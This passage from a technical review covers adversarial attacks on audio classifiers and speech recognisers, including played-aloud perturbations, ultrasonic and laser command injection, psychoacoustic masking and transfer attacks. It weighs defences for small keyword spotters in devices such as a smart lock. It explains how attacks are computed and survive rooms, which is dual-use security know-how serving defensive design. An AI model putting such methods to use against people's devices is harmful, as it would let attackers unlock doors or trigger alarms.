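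The attack worked ten times out of ten from half a metre away for all six combinations of music and phrase, at SNRs from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. These are best cases because, for each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed.

They also tested the phrase "hello world" with each step left out in turn. They could not produce a working attack without the band limit or without the noise. They could without the impulse responses, which simulate rooms, but the perturbation had to be about 14 dB louder on one piece of music and 16 dB louder on the other. At −4 dB, it was then louder than the music.

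Schönherr and colleagues wanted an attack that needed no access to the room. They simulated box-shaped rooms described by ten numbers: three for the dimensions, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and one for the reverberation time. Their program drew a new room after every ten steps, for up to 2,000 steps. They attacked Kaldi, another speech transcription system, and counted an attack as a success only if Kaldi produced the attacker's sentence with no wrong words.

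Few attacks met that standard. In the laboratory, five of 20 altered speech recordings succeeded at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and none did at 0.65 seconds. When the attack modelled longer echoes, up to 8,192 samples, two recordings succeeded at 0.65 seconds, but the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. In three other rooms, one or two recordings out of 20 worked. One still worked in an office when the loudspeaker stood outside the open door. Even a success rate of 5% is a threat, because an attacker can make many recordings and use only the best. However, the added noise would be plainly audible at these signal-to-noise ratios.

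They also report that perturbations made for rooms in general beat perturbations tailored to the laboratory. The general version did have a lower average word error. With speech recordings, Kaldi got 42% of the attacker's words wrong with the general version and 65% with the tailored one. But each version produced six complete successes across speech, music and birdsong. The safer conclusion is that knowing the room gave the attacker no clear advantage, so a designer shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar living room gives much protection.

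Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a large language model that accepts sound, by playing perturbations from a laptop and recording them on a phone. Perturbations calculated without any simulated changes to the sound succeeded 100% of the time as files but 0% of the time when played and recorded. When the calculation included random time shifts, added noise and random gaps in the frequency range, the success rate after recording was 100%. Time shifts and noise alone still gave 0%, so the increase came from adding the frequency gaps. The percentages come from repeated runs of the model with different random seeds, so they give little indication of how the result would vary between rooms.

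All three studies attacked systems far larger than a keyword spotter, and each attack had to make the system output a particular phrase. Making a small network choose any wrong word out of twelve should be easier.

### A room test with two microphones

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the most useful room test of small keyword spotters. They put two microphones of different quality on a table in a medium-sized room. One loudspeaker played 128 clips of "stop", "off" and "no", and another played the perturbations. Each loudspeaker stood either beside the microphones ("near") or at the far end of the set-up ("far"), giving four placements. The perturbations came from their earlier experiments on audio files, with ε up to 0.1. Each was apparently made for a particular clip, an advantage that an attacker facing live speech would not have.

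They set the SNR to 15 dB. For untargeted attacks they used FGSM and their grey-box method. With targeted versions of both, they tried to turn "stop" into "go", "off" into "on", and "no" into "yes". The table gives the results for two normally trained networks. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the network that takes raw samples and the second for the one that takes log-mel spectrograms. The last column gives the best targeted result across both networks and both methods.

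| Speech | Attack | Microphone | Error, no attack | Error, untargeted FGSM | Best targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | Better | 9% / 6% | 25% / 27% | 2% |
| Far | Far | Better | 35% / 17% | 80% / 74% | 9% |
| Near | Near | Better | 9% / 6% | 59% / 80% | 25% |
| Far | Near | Better | 35% / 17% | 92% / 82% | 32% |
| Near | Far | Cheaper | 16% / 11% | 30% / 28% | 2% |
| Far | Far | Cheaper | 62% / 60% | 86% / 81% | 7% |
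| Near | Near | Cheaper | 16% / 11% | 86% / 86% | 23% |
| Far | Near | Cheaper | 62% / 60% | 98% / 89% | 24% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested two networks that they had trained to resist attacks. Across all four networks and both methods, untargeted attacks produced error rates between 11% and 98%, depending mainly on placement. The highest success rate for targeted attacks was 34%, against one of the specially trained networks, with the speech far away and the attack near. With 128 clips, each figure could be off by up to nine percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

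In the column without an attack, both networks got about 60% of the words wrong with the cheaper microphone and distant speech. The device hardly worked to begin with, so the 98% error rate under attack in that placement overstates the attack's effect. For such a product, a better microphone would help more than any defence against perturbations, since it cut the log-mel network's error at a distance from 60% to 17%.

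Bhattacharya and colleagues give a single SNR, 15 dB, for all four placements, but moving a loudspeaker changes how loud it is at the microphone. In open space, sound loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If the attack left its loudspeaker 15 dB quieter than the speech, with the speech 2 metres from the microphone and the attack 25 centimetres from it, the attack would lose 18 dB less than the speech and arrive 3 dB louder. The placements that gave the highest error rates may therefore have had an SNR well below 15 dB.

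They report no test with ordinary noise of the same loudness, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the calculated pattern and how many from the extra noise. When both loudspeakers were near the better microphone, the log-mel network's error rose from 6% to 80%, which is hard to attribute to ordinary noise if the SNR was anywhere near 15 dB. The results for distant speech are more doubtful, because a network that already makes many errors may fail with any added noise.

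The targeted results give a rough check on whether the attack pattern survived the trip through the air. If noise caused 90% errors and spread them evenly over eleven wrong answers, about 8% of the clips would be labelled with the attacker's chosen word by chance. Nearby attacks reached 23% to 32%, well above that, so part of the pattern probably survived. This isn't conclusive, because noise tends to push a classifier towards particular words. Distant attacks reached 2% to 9%, which gives no sign that the pattern survived.

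Ordinary noise accounted for part of the harm in other studies that tested it, such as Gong and colleagues' desk test. Sadasivan and colleagues first added random noise and calculated noise to audio files, counting an attack as successful when the model's uncertainty exceeded its level on 99% of clean clips. At ε = 0.1, random noise succeeded on 17% of the clips and calculated noise on 63%. They then played both kinds through the air with 25 speech clips. The model's average perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about its own transcript, was 1 with clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with calculated noise. Calculated noise can therefore keep an advantage over random noise in a room, at least against that large model. The size of any advantage in Bhattacharya and colleagues' room is still unknown.

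The smart lock most closely matches the row with both loudspeakers near the microphone. In that setup, the attacker can expect to cause many missed commands but few successful changes from one chosen word to another. A burglar outside a window, trying to hide the sound of breaking glass in the room, is closer to the first row, where the attack had the least effect.

### When the attack comes late

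Distance causes only a small part of the timing problem. Sound takes about 9 milliseconds to cross a 3-metre room, while an attacker who guesses when the user will speak can easily be wrong by half a second. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested timing errors on a computer by delaying the perturbation relative to the speech by up to 500 milliseconds, half the length of a clip. They used FGSM and PGD, at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, on the raw-sample and log-mel networks.

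The results appear as curves without exact values. At both budgets, PGD perturbations kept more of their effect than FGSM ones as the delay grew, so a designer who tests for timing errors with FGSM alone will underestimate the attacker. The test again lacks a curve for ordinary noise. That curve would be nearly flat, because a delay does not change the noise. An attack whose error rate levels off at long delays may have lost its pattern and be acting as noise.

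Neither method was designed to withstand a delay. An attacker who expects one would include random time shifts when computing the attack, as Gong and colleagues did. Such an attack is the stronger test for a device that listens to live speech.

### A different microphone as an attack

When the impulse response is short, convolution amounts to multiplying each frequency band of the sound by a constant factor. A microphone that is weak at high frequencies, for example, makes the high bands of the spectrogram smaller. A long echo can't be described this way because it spills from one 25-millisecond window into the next. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (ICASSP 2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues searched for the set of band factors that harms a classifier most.

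Their perturbation is a list g with one factor for each frequency band. All factors start at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged, and each must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Here ε is therefore a proportion, unlike the limit on single samples used so far. The attack adapts PGD, and each step changes the factor for band i as follows:

gᵢ ← clip(gᵢ + α · sign(Σⱼ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢⱼ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε).

The term ∂ℓ/∂xᵢⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the spectrogram's value in band i and time window j. The sum over all windows shows whether raising the whole band would raise or lower the loss. As in PGD, α is the step size, and the clip function keeps each factor within its limits.

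The rule is an approximation because it counts all windows equally. A factor changes large values in a band more than small ones, so the exact slope would weight each window by its original value. An attack with the exact slope might do more harm. Anyone who copies the method for a keyword spotter should also apply the factors before the logarithm, because a microphone multiplies the energy in a band, which becomes an addition on a logarithmic scale. Applied to energies, ε = 0.5 allows changes between −3 dB and +1.8 dB per band, which is a modest difference between two cheap microphones.

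Dettmer and colleagues tested two classifiers, PaSST and CNN14, on Speech Commands, ESC-50 and a collection of musical notes. They trained five copies of each model for each dataset and plotted the average accuracy. On both Speech Commands and ESC-50, accuracy fell markedly even at small values of ε, and calculated filters reduced it significantly more than the worst filters found by random search. The room test lacked this kind of comparison. ESC-50 was the easiest dataset to attack, possibly because it had only 1,200 training clips.

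The attacker in this test could adjust only 128 factors for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with 16,000 adjustable samples in a second of audio. Training had also included random changes of volume and random gaps in the spectrogram, but these were evidently not enough to protect the models from worst-case changes.

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed examples, helped. Dettmer and colleagues trained one PaSST model for each value of ε from 0.1 to 1.0. Even those trained with a small ε resisted the filters much better than the original, though their accuracy on clean audio was slightly lower. Accuracy still declined once the attack exceeded the ε used in training. On the two larger datasets, Speech Commands and the musical notes, training took up to ten times as long, on data-centre graphics processors.

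PaSST and CNN14 have tens of millions of parameters, about a thousand times as many as the models in Section 1 that run on microcontrollers. The results don't show how far the accuracy of a network with 30,000 parameters would fall, or whether it has enough capacity to learn to resist attacks. The longer training would matter less for such a network because it trains quickly anyway.

An attacker cannot carry out this attack by playing a sound, because a loudspeaker adds to the user's speech, whereas a filter rescales it. The attacker would have to cover the microphone or alter a file. The method is more useful to device makers as a way to search for the worst microphone conditions a product could face. Suppliers change parts, dust collects in the opening, and a customer may put the device behind a curtain. Dettmer and colleagues suggest restricting the search to filters that represent real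 devices and rooms, which would make a better acceptance test than one based on an arbitrary ε.

### Voices made of ultrasound or light

So far the microphone has only weakened or coloured the attack. It can also create a voice that nobody in the room hears. An ideal microphone produces a voltage in proportion to the sound pressure s. A real one adds a small term that grows with the square of the pressure, as *SUAD* (2025) sets out:

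output = A·s + B·s² + …

The second term hardly matters for ordinary speech. If the strength of an ultrasonic tone rises and falls with a recorded voice, however, squaring the tone produces a copy of that voice at audible frequencies. The electronics then filter out the ultrasound and keep the voice. People nearby hear little or nothing, while the keyword spotter receives what looks like an ordinary spoken word. Software can't prevent this by removing ultrasound from the recording, because the conversion happens before the signal becomes digital.

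In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that the tiny silicon microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound. They used a laser to give commands to smart speakers from up to 110 metres away and, in another test, through a closed window from a neighbouring building. The attacker needs a line of sight to the microphone opening, and the speaker's indicator lights still come on when it accepts a command.

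Both methods inject a command that the network classifies correctly, as it would a recording of "unlock", so neither is an adversarial perturbation in the sense used so far. The lock therefore still needs its second proof. Sugawara and colleagues found that smart speakers would unlock doors for voices they had never heard, and that phones checked the owner's voice only on the wake word. A spoken PIN helps only if the device limits wrong attempts, which one popular smart lock did not do at the time. The researchers told the manufacturers before publishing in November 2019.

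The glass-break alarm has the same weakness. An attacker who can inject a voice should also be able to inject the sound of breaking glass, which would set off the siren without the family hearing any glass break. Filtering audible sound would not prevent this.

*Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes detecting artefacts that a laser leaves in the recorded signal. Other defences compare several microphones, since real sound reaches them at slightly different times, but Sugawara and colleagues note that a wide beam could light all of them at once. Differences between microphones also make detectors less reliable. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) recorded the same command on several devices and measured three features that an existing ultrasound detector uses. One feature varied by 81% between devices, and on three phones the detector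 classified the attack as a legitimate command.

A device also needs a sensible way to respond when its detector flags a possible attack, since switching the assistant off each time would let an attacker disable it at will. *SUAD* proposes emitting a universal perturbation on an ultrasonic carrier to disrupt ultrasonic commands without affecting normal speech. The jamming has to work even though the defender doesn't know in advance when the attack will come or which ultrasonic frequency it will use.

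Blocking the signal before it reaches the microphone avoids some of these problems. Ning and colleagues built a 3D-printed resin cover that needs no power or software. Its small cavities absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz, its opaque walls block light, and its side channels let speech in. They tested it on nine phones and smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. It stopped every ultrasonic attack at the longest ranges reported for those attacks, and more than 93% of attempts from half a metre. The devices still recognised all the legitimate commands in the test.

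The success rates for unprotected devices come from the original attack papers, so some attempts might have failed on the devices Ning and colleagues tested even without the cover. Ning and colleagues detected no laser light passing through the cover, but they didn't try to inject a command with the laser. They also acknowledge that the cover is bulky, can interfere with features that use ultrasound, and doesn't protect against signals injected by electromagnetic interference.

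Another part of the cover is designed to disrupt audible adversarial perturbations by strongly amplifying frequencies between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. It stopped more than 97% of attempts with five published attacks, even from 10 centimetres away, but none of those attacks took the cover into account. Because it is a fixed filter in front of the microphone, an attacker who bought one could measure its impulse response and add it to the simulated rooms. The amplification, which reached a factor of about 79 in simulation, might also interfere with a small keyword spotter. The full voice assistants in the test still worked with the cover, but a maker would have to train and test a smaller model with it in place.

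The parts that block ultrasound and light are more worth including in a product, because they remove signals that the classifier never needs. A designer of a new lock can get some of the same protection by bending the sound's path to the microphone, so that no straight line leads from outside to the sensitive part. This costs little, and the remaining attacks are ones that somebody in the room could in principle hear.

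## Choosing how raw sound is prepared for the model

The designer chooses the front end, which turns raw sound into the network's input. This choice determines which parts of the signal can affect the answer, and therefore where an attacker can usefully put a perturbation. Researchers have successfully attacked all the common front ends, so designers should choose between them mostly on accuracy, memory use and processing time. A filter that removes sounds people can't hear is a more promising defence, because it made attacks on a speech recogniser much louder.

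### From 16,000 samples to 3,920 values

A network can directly take the 16,000 samples in one second of audio. This loses no information, but the input alone takes up 32 kilobytes at 16 bits per sample, and the first layers have to learn to separate frequencies.

The log-mel front end does that separation with fixed arithmetic. With a 400-sample window starting every 160 samples, one second gives

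(16,000 − 400) ÷ 160 + 1 = 98.5, rounded down to 98 windows.

Software usually pads each window with zeros to 512 samples, because the fast Fourier transform works best on powers of two. The transform gives 257 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 Hz, each with a strength and a phase (the point in its cycle at which the wave starts). The front end keeps the power, which is the strength squared, and discards the phase. This leaves 98 × 257 = 25,186 numbers, more than the number of samples, because the windows overlap. The 40 mel filters then reduce them to 98 × 40 = 3,920.

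This loses detail within each band. The lowest band is about 90 Hz wide and the highest about 900 Hz, so a perturbation that only moves energy within a high band barely changes the network's input. MFCCs lose more detail, because keeping 20 of 40 coefficients also smooths away fine differences between neighbouring bands.

The costs below are rough counts of multiplications for one second of sound, before the network itself runs.

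| Front end | Values | What it discards | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 16,000 | Nothing | None |
| Log-mel | 3,920 | Phase, detail within bands | 0.65 million |
| MFCC | 1,960 | Also fine differences between bands | 0.7 million |
| Wavelets | Depends on the design | Usually phase | Usually more than log-mel |
| 40 learned filters, 400 samples long | 3,920 | Whatever training finds unhelpful | 1.6 million |

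A device that listens continuously can compute each log-mel window once and keep the last 98, so running the network more often requires no extra front-end computation.

A wavelet transform compares the sound with a short wave-shaped pulse, stretched to many different lengths. Short pulses locate high-frequency events precisely in time, and long pulses separate nearby low frequencies, whereas a Fourier front end uses one window length for all frequencies. Wavelets suit sounds such as breaking glass, which combine a sharp start with a longer ring.

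Learned filters replace fixed mel bands and are trained along with the rest of the network. The first layer of a network that takes raw samples is already a set of such filters. They may suit the task better, but nothing in ordinary training steers them away from sounds that people can't hear.

### How a perturbation passes through

A raw-sample network receives the perturbation exactly as the microphone recorded it. A log-mel front end discards the phase, but an attacker still has to time the perturbation, because its effect depends on how its wave lines up with the speech at the same frequency. Suppose the speech has amplitude 10 and the perturbation has amplitude 1, which is 20 dB lower. The speech alone has power 10² = 100. Adding the perturbation raises the power to 11² = 121 if the two waves line up and lowers it to 9² = 81 if they oppose each other. At 1,000 Hz, a delay of half a millisecond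 turns one case into the other.

Timing matters much less in bands where the speech has almost no energy, because the perturbation supplies nearly all the power. The logarithm also magnifies changes in these bands. Adding 3 units of energy raises a band's natural logarithm by 1.39 if the band holds 1 unit, but by only 0.003 if it holds 1,000. An attacker who can't time the sound therefore has good reason to put energy into the quiet bands.

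A designer can reduce this leverage by raising the small constant that front ends add before taking the logarithm, which is there because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. If that constant is 100, the same 3 units raise the quiet band's logarithm by only 0.03. A larger constant also makes soft speech harder to recognise, and an attacker who knows the setting can move to louder bands, but the change is easy to try.

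### Why a mel front end is no shield

A front end that reduces 16,000 numbers to 3,920 looks as if it should block an attack that needs the slope for every sample. It doesn't, because each step has a slope of its own. For window i and band j, the network receives

zᵢⱼ = log(c + Σₖ mⱼ(k) · |Sᵢ(k)|²),

where Sᵢ(k) is the Fourier value at frequency k, mⱼ(k) is the weight that filter j gives that frequency, and c is the small constant. The attacker first computes how the loss changes with each z, as training does, and then works backwards. The program divides each slope by the energy inside the logarithm, spreads it over the frequencies according to the filter weights, and multiplies by twice the Fourier value. A reverse transform turns the result into slopes for the samples of each window, and adding up the overlapping windows gives one slope for each sample that the windows cover.

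In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) built the front end into their attack on Kaldi. MFCCs add only one more multiplication by a fixed matrix, which is also easy to reverse.

Because the reduction gives the network only about one value for every four samples, many perturbations affect it in nearly the same way, and the attacker can pick the one that people are least likely to hear.

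### Spectrograms that no sound can produce

Some experiments alter the spectrogram directly instead of the waveform, as Ntalampiras did with the gunshot detector. The altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound. For example, three successive windows might cover 0 to 25, 10 to 35 and 20 to 45 milliseconds. Every moment in the middle window also lies in one of the other two, so if those two are silent, the middle one must be too. An attack on the spectrogram can still add energy to the middle window's column alone, which no sound could do.

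A one-second recording has 16,000 samples, but a table of its powers has 25,186 values, so almost no table chosen at random has a matching recording. A log-mel table has only 3,920 values, fewer than the number of samples, so this comparison doesn't rule out a match. A small change to a log-mel table will often have a matching sound, but producing that sound may require much larger changes to the samples than the attacker's budget allows.

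An attack computed on a spectrogram must be converted back into sound before it can be played, which requires estimating the phase that the spectrogram leaves out. The usual method, Griffin-Lim, starts with a guess and converts back and forth between sound and spectrogram until the two roughly agree. Part of the attack may be lost when the device computes its own spectrogram from the result. Some defences deliberately rebuild the sound to try to remove the perturbation.

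A success rate measured on altered spectrograms can therefore include attacks that nobody could play as sound. A low rate doesn't establish robustness either, because a limit on changes to the spectrogram is a poor guide to how loud the sound would be. Computing the perturbation on the waveform, through the whole front end, is a safer test. A certified radius applies only to the form of the input used in the proof, so one proved on spectrograms has the same limitation.

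### Wavelet, Fourier and MFCC inputs under attack

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, made the most detailed comparison of inputs for everyday sounds. They trained the same image network, ResNet-18, on MFCC, Fourier and wavelet spectrograms, then ran six attacks on each version. The table gives the best accuracy for each input and the largest number of gradient computations any attack needed. The last column averages their results when perturbations made for one of three networks were tried on another.

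| Input | Accuracy, ESC-50 | Accuracy, UrbanSound8K | Gradient computations, UrbanSound8K | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 70.2% | 71.3% | 2,791–3,805 | 58% |
| Fourier | 84.5% | 92.2% | 2,569–3,342 | 62% |
| Wavelet | 86.0% | 94.7% | 4,684–4,879 | 69% |

Wavelets gave the best accuracy and took the most steps to attack, but the attacks still succeeded. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a fooling rate above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all three inputs with nearly every setting. An attacker computes the perturbation beforehand on their own computer, so needing up to twice as many steps is hardly an obstacle. Perturbations also transferred best between the wavelet networks, which would help an attacker who doesn't have the exact model.

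In experiments by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, the more accurate settings for a given kind of input tended to have slightly higher fooling scores. They conclude that more accurate models are less robust, but this does not hold across kinds of input, because the wavelet networks were the most accurate and also had slightly lower fooling scores than the others.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues altered spectrogram pictures in their attacks and assumed that pictures and sounds convert freely into each other. Their comparison therefore can't show how much harder it would be to fool a wavelet network with a played sound. Wavelets may still be worth choosing for their accuracy if the processor can handle the computation. The researchers say that wavelets take more computation than the other two inputs but give no figures.

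### Attacks that cross from one input type to another

An attacker may not need to know which front end the device uses. Bhattacharya and colleagues made perturbations for each of their three keyword spotters and fed them as files to the other two. With PGD at ε = 0.1, perturbations made for the raw-sample network produced error rates of 97.0% and 92.8% on the two log-mel networks. Perturbations made for the larger and smaller log-mel networks produced error rates of 84.6% and 64.6%, respectively, on the raw-sample network.

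FGSM did better than PGD in one of these cases, reaching 82.2% when transferred from the small log-mel network to the raw-sample network. The many steps in PGD can overfit a perturbation to one model, so a test of transfer should include FGSM, which takes only one step.

Bhattacharya and colleagues again report no comparison with random noise, and at ε = 0.1 any noise that loud would presumably have caused some of these errors. Even so, a designer shouldn't count on an unusual or secret front end to keep out an attacker who can train a substitute model.

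### A support-vector machine and a model of the auditory cortex

Two defences change the features more radically. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) replaces the neural classifier with a support-vector machine, an older method that separates classes by the widest possible margin. The program cleans up a wavelet spectrogram, describes small patches of it by local changes in brightness, and groups similar patches together. The support-vector machine then classifies the sound by which groups its patches belong to.

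The new system averaged 75.1% accuracy over three collections of everyday sounds, compared with 81.2% for GoogLeNet, the best neural network. Attacks made for neural networks fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time and the new system 51%. Two attacks designed for support-vector machines fooled the new system 62% of the time on average. One of them alters the input and succeeded about 60% of the time. The other corrupts labels in the training data, which someone outside the factory can't do.

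The 51% fooling rate includes clips that the system would have misclassified without an attack. On ESC-50 with wavelet input, the system misclassified about 40% of clean clips and between 46% and 50% of attacked clips, so the attacks had little effect. But they were designed for neural networks, not for this system, and the study did not test an attack on the complete chain of cleaning, patches and vocabulary. The cleaning stage also works on images of 1,167 by 765 pixels, or nearly 900,000 values, which is far too many for a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of working memory.

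In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied a detector for the wake word "Alexa", a problem closer to this report's. They passed the log-mel input of a network published by Amazon staff through 48 fixed filters that imitate cells in the auditory cortex. Each filter responds to a particular speed of change over time and a particular spacing across frequency. Speech, unlike a steady hum, varies in characteristic patterns of this kind, so the filters should respond more strongly to speech than to many kinds of noise.

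They attacked both versions with universal perturbations, using four methods and computing gradients through the new filters. At equal ε, the attacks always did less damage to the version with cortical features. That version was also more robust to an attack disguised as plucked guitar notes. This is stronger evidence than the support-vector results because the attacks accounted for the defence and didn't require knowing the words in advance.

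However, the perturbations were audible even at an SNR of 25 dB, and the added filters made the detector miss more wake words in normal use under a strict limit on false alarms. With one false alarm allowed every ten hours, the original detector missed 7% of wake words and the modified one missed 10%. With one allowed every hour, both missed 5%.

The filters also require a lot of computation. Each covers 32 by 32 cells of the table, and applying 48 of them directly to a 98 by 40 table takes about 385 million multiplications, roughly 600 times the computation needed for the log-mel table. Splitting each filter into a time part and a frequency part would reduce this to tens of millions. That is still a lot for a small chip, and Kavalerov and colleagues tested no version designed for one.

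### How a louder sound hides a quieter one

People don't hear everything a microphone records. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes three relevant limits of hearing. Each frequency has a minimum level below which people can't hear it, even in silence, and this minimum is highest at very low and very high frequencies. A loud tone also raises the minimum for nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. After a loud sound, the ear takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover its sensitivity to quiet sounds at the same frequency. Audio compression formats such as MP3 save space by coding the masked parts coarsely.

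An attacker can put a perturbation in those places. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues did this against Kaldi, at first only with files fed directly to the recogniser, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019).

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, set out the calculation in detail. For each window of speech, their program finds the peaks loud enough to mask other sounds. It works out how far each one raises the hearing threshold at neighbouring frequencies and combines the results into one threshold, θ(k), for every frequency k. A file doesn't record how loudly someone will play it, so they set the loudest component to 96 dB. With p(k) as the perturbation's level on the same scale, the penalty for audible noise is

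the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

Added sound below the threshold receives no penalty, however large its sample values are. The attack minimises the usual loss for the target sentence plus α times this penalty.

Fooling the recogniser while keeping the perturbation under the masking threshold proved difficult to do in one step, so the attack has two stages. The first ignores masking and finds a small perturbation that fools the recogniser. The second drops the limit on the size of each sample and pushes the perturbation under the threshold. Every 20 steps, α goes up if the attack still works, and every 50 steps it comes down if the attack has failed.

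Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, transcribed each of the 1,000 perturbed recordings as the sentence the attacker had chosen. Listeners on headphones reported noise in 23% of these recordings, compared with 19% of clean ones and 66% of recordings from an earlier attack without masking. When they heard the clean and perturbed versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

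The same recordings succeeded 0% of the time in simulated rooms. After Qin and colleagues included many rooms in the calculation, about half worked, but listeners heard noise in 83% of them. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) combined a masking penalty with simulated room responses and demonstrated an attack that works on a speech recogniser when played aloud.

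To mask a perturbation, the attacker must know in advance what sound will hide it, which rules out live speech. But the attacker can play music from a phone and hide the perturbation in that. The designer should therefore test the lock with perturbed music as well as a looped hiss.

### Removing what people cannot hear

Dompteur uses the same hearing model on the defender's side. In each window of sound, the front end sets every frequency whose level is below the hearing threshold to zero before passing the sound to the recogniser. The designer can raise the threshold by a margin Φ (phi), in decibels, to remove more. A second filter keeps only 200 to 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recogniser, Kaldi, from scratch on the filtered sound so that it would learn to work without the missing parts.

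The standard Kaldi speech recognizer evidently uses information that people can't hear. Its word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the inaudible parts of the test speech. The retrained version had an error rate of 6.1% with those parts removed and 6.3% with them left in.

They then attacked 50 recordings of about five seconds each, with "send secret financial report" as the target sentence. The attacker knew the whole system and computed gradients through both filters. For each recording, they kept the quietest successful attack from four runs. The SNR here is averaged over 16-millisecond segments, and every row with a value for Φ includes the 200 to 7,000 Hz filter.

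| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary, attack with masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

With Φ = 6, the added noise was already stronger than the speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues' headline increase of 24.33 dB is the difference between the masked attack on the ordinary recogniser and the attack at Φ = 12. Only two attacks succeeded at that setting, so the rows for Φ = 6 and Φ = 9 are a better guide. The strongest setting raised the word error rate in normal use to 7.8%, from 5.6% with the frequency limit alone.

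In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the quality of attacked and clean recordings and could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean sound. The filter worked less well when the attacker started from music. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks still succeeded, with an average SNR of 16 dB.

A stronger attack may also have been possible. The gradient is zero wherever the filter removes a component, so the attacker can't use it to learn that making the component louder would get it past the filter. This is a form of gradient masking. An attack that estimated the missing gradients might succeed more often at high settings, and Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other attack strategies may work.

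Nobody has shown that Eisenhofer and colleagues' filter also works for a keyword spotter. Forcing a recogniser to output a whole sentence requires changing the audio far more than blocking one word does, so a blocking attack might need much less noise. The filter needs the full spectrum of 257 frequencies and a new threshold for each window. Eisenhofer and colleagues call the overhead minimal, but they measured it on a server. The threshold for silence is also hard to set, because a microphone signal has no fixed relation to loudness in the room unless the maker calibrates it.

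A filter that makes attacks audible helps protect the lock, because an owner who hears one can check the door. The same filter would help the glass-break alarm much less, because nobody would hear the perturbation if a burglar broke a window while the house was empty.

### Gain control, clipping and band limits

Automatic gain control turns quiet recordings up and loud ones down before they reach the front end. It multiplies speech and perturbation by the same factor, so the SNR stays the same but the perturbation size ε changes. If the device amplifies soft speech tenfold, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 at the microphone reaches the network with ε = 0.01. Anyone who reports robust accuracy should say whether they measured ε before or after gain control.

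In 2022, Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested attacks on networks that classify everyday sounds from raw audio samples. Multiplying the attacked recordings by a small random factor restored the correct answer. This simple defence may not stop stronger attacks, because the ones tested had lowered performance by only 30% on average, which suggests that their perturbations barely pushed recordings across the boundary between two classes. An attacker can also account for random gains when calculating the perturbation, just as others account for random room acoustics.

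A cruder attack on gain control is to play a loud burst just before the command. The device lowers the gain in response, which leaves the command too quiet to recognise. Limiting how fast and how far the gain can fall reduces this risk.

When a sound exceeds the range the converter can store, the converter clips it, recording every larger value as the maximum. Deliberate clipping at a lower level would limit very loud attacks, but it distorts loud speech and adds frequencies. It also makes simple tests unreliable, because the gradient at a clipped sample is zero and FGSM or PGD may not change that sample. A tester should replace the zero with an approximate gradient before concluding that clipping helps.

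Band limits take almost no work to add, because the designer only has to leave out some mel filters. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested them without the hearing filter. With a band of 300 to 7,000 Hz, 18 of 20 attacks on Kaldi succeeded, at an average SNR of 7.8 dB. Narrowing the band to 300 to 3,000 Hz reduced the successes to 11, at 7.3 dB, and raised the word error rate from 5.9% to 6.4%. The attacks that still succeeded were only slightly louder, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. A band limit would do nothing against Yakura and Sakuma's over-the-air attack, which used only frequencies that a keyword spotter needs.

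A device has to filter out high frequencies before it reduces the sampling rate. If it records at 48,000 samples a second and keeps every third sample without filtering, a tone at 15,000 Hz, which many adults can't hear, appears in the recording at 1,000 Hz. No later filter can separate it from speech. Removing everything above 8,000 Hz before dropping samples prevents this.

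## Training a small model to resist perturbations

An attacker who can compute gradients through any front end can get perturbations past it, so the network itself has to withstand them. Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed clips and computes new perturbations as the weights change. All the extra computation happens before the product ships. *TinyML Security* (2024) describes training-based defences as the most realistic kind for very small devices, because cleaning the input often takes more computation than such a device can spare.

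### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ (theta) that make the average loss over the training clips small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average, over all clips x with class y, of max ℓ(h(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

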